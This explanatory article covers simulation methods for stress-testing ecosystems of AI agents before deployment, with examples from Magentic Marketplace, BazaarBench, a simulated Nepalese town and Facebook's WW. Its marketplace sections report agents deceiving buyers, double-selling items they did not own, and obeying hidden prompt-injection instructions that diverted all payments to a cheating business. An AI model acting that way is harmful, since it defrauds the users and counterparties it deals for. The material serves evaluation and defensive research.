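# Large-scale simulation for stress-testing AI agent ecosystems before deployment

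## What an ecosystem simulation is and what single-agent tests miss

An ecosystem simulation is a computer model in which many AI agents interact in an artificial world, so that testers can observe how the whole group behaves before any agent reaches real customers, markets or machines. Each is a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually with a memory and tools such as a browser or a payment account. An agent ecosystem is a population of these agents, often from several developers, that shares an environment with people and ordinary software. Testers look for systemic failures, such as a market collapse, which arise from the interaction and can occur even when no single agent is faulty.

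Agent ecosystems already exist outside the laboratory. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a Reddit-style social platform that admits only AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, though not all of them were necessarily active. The paper also notes that there is little evidence about which failures occur in practice when agents run continuously among people and other agents. Safety research has mostly not studied this setting. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that the field developed around one model answering one query, which was broadly adequate while people used models that way.

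### The parts of an agent-based model

Ecosystem simulations descend from agent-based models, in which many agents follow their own rules and the overall outcome arises from their interactions. To study traffic jams, for example, a researcher programs the drivers and the road but not the jam itself, then runs the model to see whether one forms.

A typical agent-based model consists of agents, the relationships through which they interact, and their environment (Macal, 2018, *Tutorial on Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*). The modeller also needs a schedule to run the model and measurements to learn from it. The standard format for describing such models, set out in *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm, 2020), includes both.

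Suppose fifty shops sell the same kettle on one website, and each uses a program to set its price. The programs are the agents. Each has a state (its stock, its cash, its current price) and a behaviour that determines its actions from the information it receives. The website, its fees and the demand for kettles form the environment.

The interaction rules determine who can affect whom. Agents may be on a grid, on a map or in a network, and in most models each one meets only a few others at a time. Grimm distinguishes direct interaction, as when one agent trades with another, from mediated interaction, in which agents affect each other through something they share. The kettle sellers may never exchange a message, but they affect each other by competing for the same buyers.

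The schedule fixes the order in which things happen, and it can change the result even when the agents and their rule stay the same. Suppose every kettle starts at 100 euros and every program sets its price 1 per cent below the cheapest rival. If all fifty programs read the prices first and then change them together, each moves to 99. If they act in turn, the first moves to 99, the second to 98.01, and the fiftieth to about 60.50 in the same round. Grimm warns that scheduling can have very strong effects on results, and a real website has no official order of moves for the tester to copy.

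Measurements are the values the program records and the times at which it records them. An average price can hold steady while a dozen shops close, so a tester who records only averages may miss the failure. One item on Grimm's checklist is therefore whether an analysis looked at the spread across agents as well as the mean.

### Why the whole cannot be read off its members

In a classic demonstration from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he or she joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

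If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

If F(x) is the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), because everyone whose threshold has been reached riots at the next step. The riot stops growing at the first r where F(r) = r. In the original crowd F(1%) is 2%, so the riot grows past 1%, but in the altered crowd F(1%) is 1%, so it stops there.

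The jump that Granovetter found with evenly spread thresholds also appears when the thresholds follow a bell curve. With a mean of 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2. Chance differences in who turns up have a similar effect. If a random 100 people gather in a city whose population has the original even spread of thresholds, the probability that the crowd contains no instigator is 0.37, and the probability that it has exactly one instigator but nobody with threshold 1 is 0.14. So about half of the crowds drawn from the same city produce at most one rioter.

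A better objection, made much later, is that real people don't act with complete certainty the moment a riot reaches their threshold, as Granovetter's do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly around it, and let rioters drop out again. In one setting, people acted against their threshold about 3 per cent of the time on average, and noise on this scale largely removed the group's sensitivity to small changes in its membership. Language models are also somewhat random, since the same input can produce different outputs, so a population of them may well be less sensitive to such changes than Granovetter's crowd.

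This is only partly reassuring. Macy and Evtushenko also found that a little noise can start a cascade in a group that would otherwise not have one, and that the effects of chance are stronger in larger groups. The people in their model also err independently of one another. Agents that run on the same underlying model might err in the same direction at the same time, which would weaken the smoothing.

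A tester can measure every individual perfectly and still not know how the group will behave. If the tester interviewed all 100 people and reported only their average threshold, the two crowds would seem identical. The tester could work out the result from the full list of thresholds, but only by applying the rule for who reacts to whom, which amounts to running the simulation.

### What testing one agent at a time leaves out

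Language-model agents don't even have a fixed threshold to write down. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute. An agent's behaviour depends on everything it has observed so far, including earlier messages, changes in its surroundings and the accumulating record of the task. The same agent may behave quite differently after several rounds with others than it did at the start. Tests that use single prompts cannot show this change, and there are far too many possible histories to write out as test cases.

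Reid and colleagues conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", even in what should be the easy case, where one organisation configures and controls every agent. For example, a personnel agent processes a new employee, IT agents grant access, and finance agents set up the payroll, and all nominally share the same goal. The report lists six ways such a group can fail. One agent's mistake can spread through the others and grow. Messages can lose their meaning, or a conversation can go round in circles. Agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input, which the report calls monoculture collapse. Agents can endorse each other's errors, which defeats the purpose of having one check another. They can act on false assumptions about another agent's knowledge or goals. Finally, each agent can pursue a goal that is sensible for itself but leaves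 the group worse off.

A single-agent test could find the causes of some of these problems. For example, a tester can show one agent invented messages from colleagues who all make the same mistake, and see whether it goes along with them. But the test cannot measure how far the mistake would spread, because that depends on who reads whose messages and who acts first.

The report is guidance for risk managers, so the measured evidence here comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), an experiment with simulated financial markets. It replaced conventional trading algorithms with language-model agents of varying capability and measured the effect on the market. The more of these agents took part, the closer the market price came to the true value. This held for every model family tested (models from one developer that share a lineage). The benefit disappeared when the agents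 shared an information environment. When the information they all relied on was misleading, the market could become less stable than one made up only of noise traders, who trade without any information.

Agents that read the same material and reason well about it tend to do the same thing, and this correlation caused the trouble. The correlation increased with capability, so a more capable model could pose the greater risk to the market. A developer who tested the models one by one would rank them by capability but could not detect this risk, because correlation exists only between agents.

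### Language models in place of written rules

Until recently, modellers had to write the behaviour of every agent in an agent-based model by hand. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes how theorists spoke of intelligent, adaptive agents while the code mostly contained if-then statements or simple optimisation. Social scientists complained that people don't behave this way and that the rules often reflected little more than the modeller's hunches.

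With a language model, the modeller does not have to write rules for how agents behave. The modeller gives each agent a description of who it is, a memory that stores and retrieves events, and often a planning step. The model then generates the behaviour, so agents can argue, remember past insults and change their plans. An early demonstration in 2023 placed such agents in a small artificial world resembling the video game The Sims, and the field grew quickly afterwards.

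Language models make simulated agents more realistic but their behaviour harder to explain. If a crowd of rule-based agents riots, the modeller can trace the riot to a line of code. With a language model, as Larooij and Törnberg point out, nobody can say exactly why a given input led to a given output. The models also tend to portray social groups as stereotypes, and an agent may recall events that never happened to it. A subtler problem is that a model trained on accounts of a historical episode may reproduce it from memory, so the simulation appears to have generated a result that was already in the training data.

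Most of this criticism concerns language models that play people, and it is much weaker when a model plays itself. A company that intends to deploy a purchasing agent can put that same agent into the simulation, where it is called the agent under test. The company then needn't ask whether the agent resembles a human buyer. Any person, firm or somebody else's agent that the tester cannot put into the simulation needs a simulated substitute, called a stand-in.

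The agent under test has to be configured as it will be in deployment. For Reid and colleagues, this includes the model, instructions, tools and memory, as well as the access controls and monitoring around them. Group behaviour can be so sensitive to these details that rewording a prompt or adding one tool in effect creates a different agent. They suggest deliberately rewording the prompts, without changing the intent, to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

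When a simulation runs the real agents, the remaining doubt is about how well it represents the environment, the people and other firms' agents. How much doubt remains depends on who owns the system. In the single-company case that the Gradient Institute considers, every AI agent can be an agent under test, and only customers, staff and outside services need stand-ins. In an open market, most of the agents need stand-ins too. A shop can include its own pricing agent, but it has to guess what instructions its forty-nine rivals have given theirs.

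Even a real agent can behave unrepresentatively in a poor test environment, because its actions depend on what surrounds it. A tester who gives the agent four tools cannot find out that it chooses badly among forty. Neat, structured inputs hide trouble with messy ones, and a short run ends before the agents have begun to adapt to one another. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) take this last point further in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, arguing that most current simulations have predefined tasks and fixed surroundings, whereas in real societies agents and their environment change each other. Their criticism of fixed surroundings is fair, although a tester deciding whether to release a system will probably want less unpredictability than they would welcome.

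### Finding, explaining and predicting

A simulation good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. Grimm asks modellers to state their purpose precisely enough for a reader to judge whether the model achieved it, and does not accept "explore" as a purpose. Three purposes matter most for agent ecosystems, and each requires stronger evidence than the one before.

The least demanding use of a simulation is to find possible failures. If the kettle sellers drive the price below cost in even one run, we know these agents can do so in that world. The simulated world can be crude, as long as someone then checks whether the conditions that led to the failure could arise in reality. Finding no failures proves far less, and Reid and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of safety. To find rare failures, they prefer to disturb the simulation deliberately, such as by breaking a tool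 or adding a malfunctioning agent, rather than repeat it many times under normal conditions.

Explaining a failure takes more work, because the tester has to change the suspected cause, hold everything else constant, and see whether the failure goes away. The trading experiment does this by comparing markets with and without a shared information environment. Even a successful explanation shows only that a mechanism is sufficient to produce the failure. Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern, and simulation alone cannot establish which one is responsible. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, for example, showed that a city can become sharply segregated even when its residents would tolerate a fair number of neighbours from the other group. It did not show that any actual city became segregated this way, and Larooij and Törnberg object that it drew attention away from structural racism and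 from redlining, the refusal of loans in certain neighbourhoods.

Prediction means estimating how often a failure will happen in a particular deployment, or how bad it will be. To support such estimates, a simulation needs a record of correctly predicting facts about the real system that its makers did not know when they built it. A good fit to old data is weak evidence, because a model with enough adjustable settings can fit nearly anything. Adding detail does not necessarily help either. Reid and colleagues observe that as a simulation grows more complex, it can look more like a realistic system in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any specific one.

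They offer a rough remedy borrowed from engineering, the safety factor. They estimate the failure rate in deployment by multiplying the share of runs in which the failure occurs by a factor n, which is larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. With a factor of 5, a failure in 2 per cent of runs gives an estimated rate of 10 per cent. This is better than taking the 2 per cent at face value, but n is a judgement about how wrong the simulation might be, and without data from real deployments there is little to base it on. The method also doesn't help with failures that never appeared in any run, because their estimated rate is zero whatever the factor.

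## Defining the failure and building the simulated world

A tester has to define failure before building the simulated world, because the definition determines what the world must contain and what the program must record. A failure criterion is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, under which a run counts as a failure. A run is one execution of the simulation from start to end, with its own random seed. For example, "at least ten of the fifty shops sell below cost for seven simulated days in a row" is a failure criterion, while "the kettle market collapses" is too vague to check. To apply this criterion, the tester needs a cost for every kettle, a calendar and a daily record of every shop's price.

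If the tester picks the threshold after seeing the results, almost any outcome can pass. Testers may also be tempted to decide which runs to discard after seeing the results. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, set a minimum number of tourist arrivals before collecting any data. One run had 56 arrivals against a minimum of 56.5, and they dropped it even though it had passed every other check.

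The criterion also has to cover the right people. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulated the sale of hotel rooms with optional extras and tested two platform rules meant to protect buyers. With a scripted seller that maximised its profit, the rules made buyers better off by 44.0 units on average but made the seller worse off by 68.5, a net loss of 24.5. With a scripted seller that forced unwanted extras on buyers, buyers again gained 44.0, but the seller lost only 25.3, a net gain of 18.7. A tester who measured only the buyers' gain would see the same result in both markets.

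### What agents can do and see

A failure can occur in a simulation only if the simulated world allows the actions that cause it. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which agents trade on behalf of their users. Agents can take 31 kinds of action, including listing items, haggling, arranging meetups and reporting other users. Accepting an offer does not reserve the item, because people on real marketplaces often arrange sales by message. A seller can therefore promise one phone to two buyers, and agents running on all five tested models tried to do this under ordinary instructions. The simulation would not have revealed this behavior if the software had reserved items automatically.

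The tester must also decide whether the software should block a forbidden action or only record it. For the first 30 simulated days, BazaarBench blocked listings whose titles matched nothing in the seller's inventory. In the later test runs, it allowed and logged them. Blocking makes sense when the real platform does the same and the tester wants to know whether the whole system is safe. Logging shows more about what the agents would do if the check failed.

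What an agent can see matters just as much. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), buyers see only the advertised quality and the price, and discover the true quality after paying. If they knew it beforehand, there would be no fraud to study, so the program has to store the true quality where buyers can't see it. Wang and colleagues keep a record of each item's condition when it enters the market and compare it with the seller's description.

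A language-model agent sees the simulated world as text, so the wording of that text is part of the design. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published experiment in which 24 agents play a game that rewards pairs for choosing the same letter, until the whole group settles on one. The original instructions ask the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, the share of runs that settled on one particular letter rose from 0.35 to 1.00, with 20 runs in each condition. They used a different model from the original study, so the size of the effect applies only to their version. Most people would write instructions for a game as if talking to a player, so this change is easy to make by mistake.

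*The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) offers the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". With language models, that means keeping the exact prompts.

### Time, population and baseline

Time can advance in fixed steps, or each agent can act whenever it is ready. BazaarBench uses steps of two simulated hours and gives each agent its own probability of acting in each step, so some trade all day and others rarely appear. The tester must also run each simulation long enough for slow failures to develop.

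The next step is to create the population of agents. Wang and colleagues took 20,367 real items and their prices from a public sample of eBay listings and grouped the items by brand, category and price. Each agent received an inventory from one group, and a language model then invented a personality and trading history to match.

An invented population can spoil a test without anyone noticing. In Zhu and Chang's hotel market, each buyer had an outside option, the value of walking away. This value was negative for 43 of the 60 buyers, so they had reason to accept even a fairly poor offer. The researchers point out the problem and decline to draw conclusions about real markets from these buyers.

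Finally, the tester needs a baseline, because a result such as "twelve shops sold below cost" means little without something to compare it with. The baseline can come from people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares its simulated results with those of a 2011 experiment with human subjects. For a company about to release an agent, a more useful baseline is often the same world without that agent. Wang and colleagues ran markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, saved them, and continued from copies for another seven days. In each copy, the model under test took over the same 20 agents, with their existing stock, histories and unfinished deals. Any difference between two copies must then come from the model, the instructions or chance, and chance matters here because they ran each combination only once.

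A careless baseline can produce a false effect. In their first version, Zhu and Chang found that the two platform rules raised welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units for small, medium and large versions of the same language model. But the agents under the rules had also used an offer form that let buyers choose extras one by one, while buyers without the rules had to take or leave the whole package. When both groups used the same form, the differences became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, which showed that the form had produced the apparent benefit for the two smaller models.

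### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft had to make all of these choices for Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulated market it released in October 2025. In it, assistant agents shop on behalf of customers, and service agents sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025).

The agents connect to a central server through three endpoints, which are addresses for different kinds of request. An agent joins the market through "register", looks up the available actions through "protocol", and carries them out through "action". Because agents look up the actions while running, a researcher can add refunds or reviews later without rewriting every agent.

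Agents in the experiments could take five actions: search for businesses, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment, and receive messages. Only the customers' agents could search and pay, and only the businesses' agents could propose orders. Customers could not leave reviews or warn anyone else, so a restaurant could not develop a bad reputation.

A program generates the synthetic customers and businesses from a list of dishes or services, each with an average price and a spread around it. Every customer wants one to three of these items, plus one or two amenities such as outdoor seating or live music. The program then creates several businesses around each customer's wishes, adds unrelated items to their menus, and gives only some of them the right amenities. A language model writes the names, descriptions and requests. At first the customer's agent does not know which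 restaurants have live music, and the restaurants do not know the customer's budget, so they have to talk. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 and 300. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

They measure what a customer gets out of a transaction with a simple formula:

U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, set at twice the average price of the items. F, the fit, is 1 if the transaction includes every requested item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. P is the price paid, and U is the resulting utility.

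Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas and live music, and flautas cost 11 dollars on average, so V is 22. If the agent buys them for 10 dollars at a restaurant with live music, the utility is 22 × 1 − 10 = 12. If it buys them for 9 dollars at a restaurant without music, the utility is 22 × 0 − 9 = −9, which is worse than buying nothing. This is rather harsh, since most people would still enjoy the flautas, but it means an agent can't score well with a purchase that only partly meets the request. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed transactions, including those like the second purchase.

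The researchers compared the agents with four simple rules for choosing a restaurant. The weakest rule picks at random among all restaurants that serve the right dishes. Another picks the cheapest of these and ignores amenities. A better rule picks at random among the restaurants that meet the whole request. The optimal rule picks the cheapest of those, which is the best any agent could do. Each rule uses different information, so the comparison helps show what the agents are missing.

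In the perfect search condition, where the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the optimum. Bansal and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter online summary, lists GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet. When agents had to write their own queries and page through the results, the commercial models achieved lower welfare than under perfect search but still beat the two rules that ignore amenities.

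As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, by 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 per cent for Sonnet 4. A larger drop does not necessarily mean a worse model. According to Microsoft's summary, welfare fell more for GPT-4.1 (from about 1,850 to 1,700) than for GPT-4o (from about 1,550 to 1,450), but it remained higher for GPT-4.1 throughout.

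Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, but its welfare still fell. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's context and make the earliest proposals more likely to be poor.

That would matter a great deal, because the agents tended to accept whichever proposal arrived first, even though the utility formula does not reward speed. They chose the first proposal between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and the researchers estimate that being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The effect was weaker in some cases, such as GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the first proposal did 4.5 times as well as the third.

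If customers' agents take the first offer, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cooking well or charging less, and its rivals have to speed up too. Bansal and colleagues predict this race for speed but did not observe it, because the businesses in their market do not learn from past sales.

The way the simulation handles time probably helped the researchers notice the customer's preference for the first proposal. According to *Agents*, a page of Microsoft's documentation for the software, each agent runs in a continuous loop, so proposals can arrive one after another. In a market with two-hour steps, several might reach the customer together, and the preference could easily go unnoticed.

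The researchers also let some businesses cheat, with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions aimed at the customer's agent. Some models were almost unaffected, but hidden instructions led others to send every payment to the cheating business. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the figures apply to the agents of 2025. The simulated market also works with newer models, and Microsoft later tested agents on a live internal platform.

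### A town where the money stopped

Magentic Marketplace does not follow the money after a customer pays, but Regmi and colleagues built a world in which it can keep circulating. Their September 2026 study models the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses on a real map and 100 language-model agents. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some own a business, for which they can set prices and pay wages. Each agent has 19 possible actions and can perceive only what is within 80 metres. The world advances in simulated one-hour steps, but the agents wake and act at different moments within the hour. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

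The main experiment compared quiet towns, where tourists arrived at a rate of 0.5 per hour, with busy towns, where they arrived at 6 per hour. It included about nine runs of each.

| Outcome | Quiet town | Busy town | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses making any sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
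| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Prices barely moved either. Owners changed about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 menu prices in both kinds of town. Wages amounted to 90 per cent of business revenue in the quiet town but only 20 per cent in the busy town.

Regmi and colleagues could tell where the extra money stopped because no transaction in their simulated world can create or destroy a rupee. Money enters through an account for tourist spending and leaves through a government account, with records kept for both. All other money is held by an agent or in a business's till or bank account. The researchers also checked that the change in each agent's balance equaled the sum of its recorded transactions, and it did in all 91 runs they used.

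Tourists spent about 1.05 million rupees more in the busy town, while wages rose by about 7,000. Because the accounts were closed, the researchers could trace the extra money to the businesses and see that it did not continue into wages. Without closed accounts, a bug might have deducted money from one account without adding it to another, or workers might have been gaining through some payment that nobody logged.

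They could also split the rise in revenue exactly into two factors: 1.50 times as many active businesses and 3.07 times as much revenue per business. This requires only a complete list of sales. Conservation of money matters for the stronger claim that the money went no further.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. After 311 simulated hours, or about 13 days, the agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money. Two separate estimates suggest that they spent 3 to 4 per cent of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent. So even if businesses had paid higher wages, the workers might well have saved the extra money.

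The simulation showed where the money stopped, but not why. Owners used the action for setting prices about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions by all agents, so perhaps they seldom considered it. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but they did not test this. Some of the apparent failure may also be ordinary caution, since few real cafés would raise wages or reprint their menus within two weeks of a busy season starting.

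The study's own results give reason to be cautious about short runs. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.964 between the start and the end. After 12 weeks the correlation was 0.832, and in the only 26-week run it was 0.752. But all the longer runs had a normal number of tourists, so nobody knows whether wages in the busy town would eventually have risen.

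### When every task succeeds

The town did well on task completion, with about 96 per cent of the agents' economic actions succeeding. The agents started their shifts and bought their meals, but hardly any of the extra money reached the workers. Magentic Marketplace has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the meal without live music counts as a completed sale.

Counting failed tasks can also mislead. In the town, invitations to talk failed about 97 per cent of the time with the main model, and three social actions accounted for 79.6 per cent of all failures. They usually failed because the designers had limited how many conversations an agent could join. The agents kept trying after hitting that limit thousands of times, which is a real weakness but is little evidence about the local economy. Without those three actions, the failure rate was 4.0 per cent. A tester who looked only at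 the overall rate could miss both the broken social actions and the missing wages.

BazaarBench measured the gap directly in newer models, including GPT-5.5. When the tested agents received instructions to exploit other traders, the share of the tested sellers' deals that went through although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised rose from 15.4 to 33.4 per cent. Sales and earnings figures alone would not have revealed this. The share of agreed deals that went through hardly changed, from 86 to 83 per cent, and the agents' average simulated earnings rose from 20 to 33 dollars a week, mostly from selling things they had never owned.

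Wang and colleagues then counted the deals again, assuming that a buyer who had inspected the item before confirming would have refused it if it was missing or worse than described. On this count, completion fell from 70 per cent under ordinary instructions to 56 per cent under the hostile ones. This generously assumes that buyers notice every defect, but it brings the measure closer to what they care about.

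A better criterion is therefore based on the state of the world after the transaction: who has the phone, what condition it is in, and where the money went. A simulation can record all of this perfectly because its designers decide what is true. A real marketplace usually has only the seller's description and, some days later, the buyer's complaint.

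## Running bots on a copy of the real platform

Researchers wrote the software for BazaarBench, Magentic Marketplace and the Nepalese town from scratch, and had to decide how each part of the world would work. A company that owns a platform can skip much of this by running bots on the platform's own software, while keeping them isolated from real users. Engineers at Facebook named this approach web-enabled simulation. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach and Facebook's system, WW, which runs on several hundred million lines of code. According to Facebook (2020), the name WW marks the system as a smaller version of the World Wide Web.

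When one WW bot sends another a friend request, the request goes through the same back-end code as a real person's, so the simulation includes any mistakes in that code, even ones nobody knows about. The designers of an artificial market, by contrast, have to know that accepting an offer doesn't reserve the item before they can program it that way.

The bots call Facebook's internal code directly instead of loading pages or pressing buttons, so they would miss a fault in the visible app. Using the real code also doesn't make the bots behave like real people. Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, how much a simulation uses the real platform, from end-user realism, how closely the bots behave like its users. WW has platform realism by design, but engineers have to work for end-user realism, and how much they need depends on the test.

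### A scammer and its targets

One use of WW is to test rules that might hinder scammers. Ahlgren and colleagues outline how this works but leave out the details that would help real scammers. The simplest version needs only two bots, a scammer and a possible victim.

The engineers first create test accounts and an artificial network of friendships for the scammer bot to search. They then decide what each bot can do and see. Actions, such as sending a message, change the platform, while observations do not. Reading a message involves both, because fetching it can also show the sender that it was read.

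The scammer bot learns to find suitable targets through reinforcement learning. It acts, observes the result, receives a reward that depends on how well it finds targets, and adjusts its behaviour. The targets follow fixed rules that imitate how likely victims behave. The program moves a virtual clock forward, lets the next bot act, records the result, and repeats these steps until the run reaches its stopping point.

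Engineers can change the rules without rewriting the platform's code, because every action and observation passes through an adjustable layer between the bots and the platform, called the mechanism. To test a limit of 20 searches for strangers per day, they add it to the mechanism and run the simulation again. If the scammer found 30 targets in a simulated week without the limit and finds 12 with it, the limit looks promising. Each scammer bot can have its own version of the rule, so a search program can try many limits at once and average the results over repeated runs.

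The search program can't score rules only by the number of targets found, since a ban on all messages would stop every scam. It also has to look for rules that ordinary users would barely notice. Some rules can work even if nobody can tell who the scammers are, for example by hiding likely victims from them. Developers make the final decision on what goes into the platform, and a staged release to real users can follow.

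A scammer trained without the limit may do badly under it only because it has not yet learned a way around it, so it needs more training under the limit before the comparison is fair. Ahlgren and colleagues suggest letting the scammers and the rules improve against each other, but they list this as an open problem. The targets are another weakness, because they follow rules based on engineers' guesses about victims. The paper gives no figures for how much any rule reduced scams, either in WW or on Facebook.

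### Faults between users

Facebook's engineers found that as many as 25 per cent of the most damaging bugs on the live platform were "social bugs", which arise through interaction between users. Ordinary tests usually follow one user through the system, and test designers even try to keep test accounts apart because their interactions make the results erratic. WW is designed to test those interactions.

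For example, every test of sending a single message may pass while the community as a whole starts sending fewer messages. To find some bugs of this kind in Messenger, the engineers had a group of bots regularly message each other and watched for a drop in the total number of messages. The bots did not have to hold realistic conversations. Because the total can drop by any amount, the engineers have to choose how large a drop should raise an alarm.

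A stricter test can check privacy by having one bot repeatedly try to open another bot's private photos. If the attempts have always failed and one succeeds after a code change, the change has probably broken a privacy rule.

Ahlgren and colleagues estimate that at least 10 per cent of the social bugs had a suitable automatic check. If the 25 per cent figure is right, that is at least 2.5 per cent of the most damaging bugs, a small share given that this was the company's most computationally intensive kind of testing. The simulation is also slow because it can run only as fast as the platform's own software. If the bots act much faster than people, their requests may collide in ways that real users' requests would not, and engineers would then spend time investigating faults caused by the bots' speed.

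### How WW differs from an ordinary digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real system, updated with data from that system. NASA coined the term in 2010. According to the technology think tank Antikythera, the agency traces the idea to the replicas of space capsules it used in the 1950s and 1960s. During a flight, engineers changed the replica to match what the astronauts reported. After an oxygen tank blew out on Apollo 13 in 1970, engineers in Houston used fifteen simulation devices to find a way to bring the crew home.

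An ordinary digital twin models a physical object, and its makers have to keep correcting the model as the object changes. WW simulates a platform that is already software, so it can run the platform's own code. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* calls this kind of twin "cyber cyber". It runs alongside the platform, draws on its behaviour and contributes to it. When developers change the platform's code, they don't have to update a separate model of it. But they still have to model the users, and to update the bots when users' habits change.

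### Testing the simulator without a right answer

If the number of messages in WW falls after a code change, the platform may have a new bug, or WW itself may be faulty. Developers test an ordinary program by comparing its output with the correct answer, but nobody knows how many messages a thousand bots should send in a day.

Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking how the results of different runs relate. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations (2022)* defines a metamorphic relation as a property that must hold across several inputs and their outputs. The tester runs a source test, runs a follow-up test with the input changed in a known way, and checks whether the two outputs have the required relation.

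Suppose 1,000 bots exchange messages for a simulated day, writing only on a fixed schedule or in reply to someone. The simulator reports 43,120 messages, which might be right or wrong. The tester then switches off sending for 100 of the bots and runs the day again. If x stands for the original settings, x′ for the changed ones and f for the number of messages, the relation is:

f(x′) ≤ f(x)

The test passes if the simulation produces 39,000 messages after some bots are silenced. A count of 47,000 suggests an error, because silencing bots should not increase the number of messages. If the bots behave randomly, a small rise could be due to chance, so the tester should compare averages over several runs.

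Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a simulator that lost every second message would probably lose them in both runs and still satisfy the relation. Testers therefore need many relations that expose different errors.

Facebook built a tool called MIA to test WW this way. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) reports that MIA had over 40 metamorphic test cases, and that a substantial subset gave results within 20 minutes, quick enough for MIA to comment automatically on code changes while developers were still reviewing them.

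The tool also dealt with flaky tests, which can pass and then fail even though the code hasn't changed. About 50 per cent of the online tests were flaky, compared with none in an offline mode. Running offline probably makes the tests less realistic, since Facebook describes its mix of online and offline simulation as a trade-off between speed, scale and realism.

Writing the relations takes expertise, and researchers have started using language models for part of this work. In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations (2026)*, a group of language-model agents reads a simulation's specification, proposes relations, and turns them into executable tests. Someone should still check the proposed relations, because a correct simulator will fail a test based on a false one.

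### What became of WW

In July 2020, Facebook said the project was at a research-only stage. The company, now called Meta, later used WW regularly, mostly to find ordinary software faults. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) describes two applications.

The first is the Test Universe, a simulated social network that opened to employees in November 2022. By August 2023, it had over 80,000 test users, which posted and messaged each other every day. An employee can take over one of these accounts to try a new feature among simulated friends and posts. More than 21,000 employees had done so by then.

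The second application is automatic testing. Meta already had a program, Sapienz, that logs into an app and explores it, looking for crashes. It used to start with an empty account, which had no messages or friends and so gave it little to explore. Meta now lets test users interact in WW first, so each account has a history when Sapienz logs in. Alshahwan and colleagues compared the two methods on ten successive test versions of each app.

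| App | Crashes found with empty accounts | Crashes found with account histories | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Android | 120 | 386 | 222% |
| Facebook, iOS | 24 | 31 | 29% |
| Messenger, Android | 50 | 63 | 26% |
| Messenger, iOS | 43 | 52 | 21% |
| Instagram, Android | 23 | 28 | 22% |
| All | 260 | 560 | 115% |

The total more than doubled, but 266 of the 300 additional crashes were in Facebook's Android app. Without that app, the increase is about 24 per cent. Account histories still helped in every app, and over the ten versions they missed no crash that the empty accounts found. The experiment counted only crashes, so it provides little evidence of how well WW finds social bugs or predicts what a community will do.

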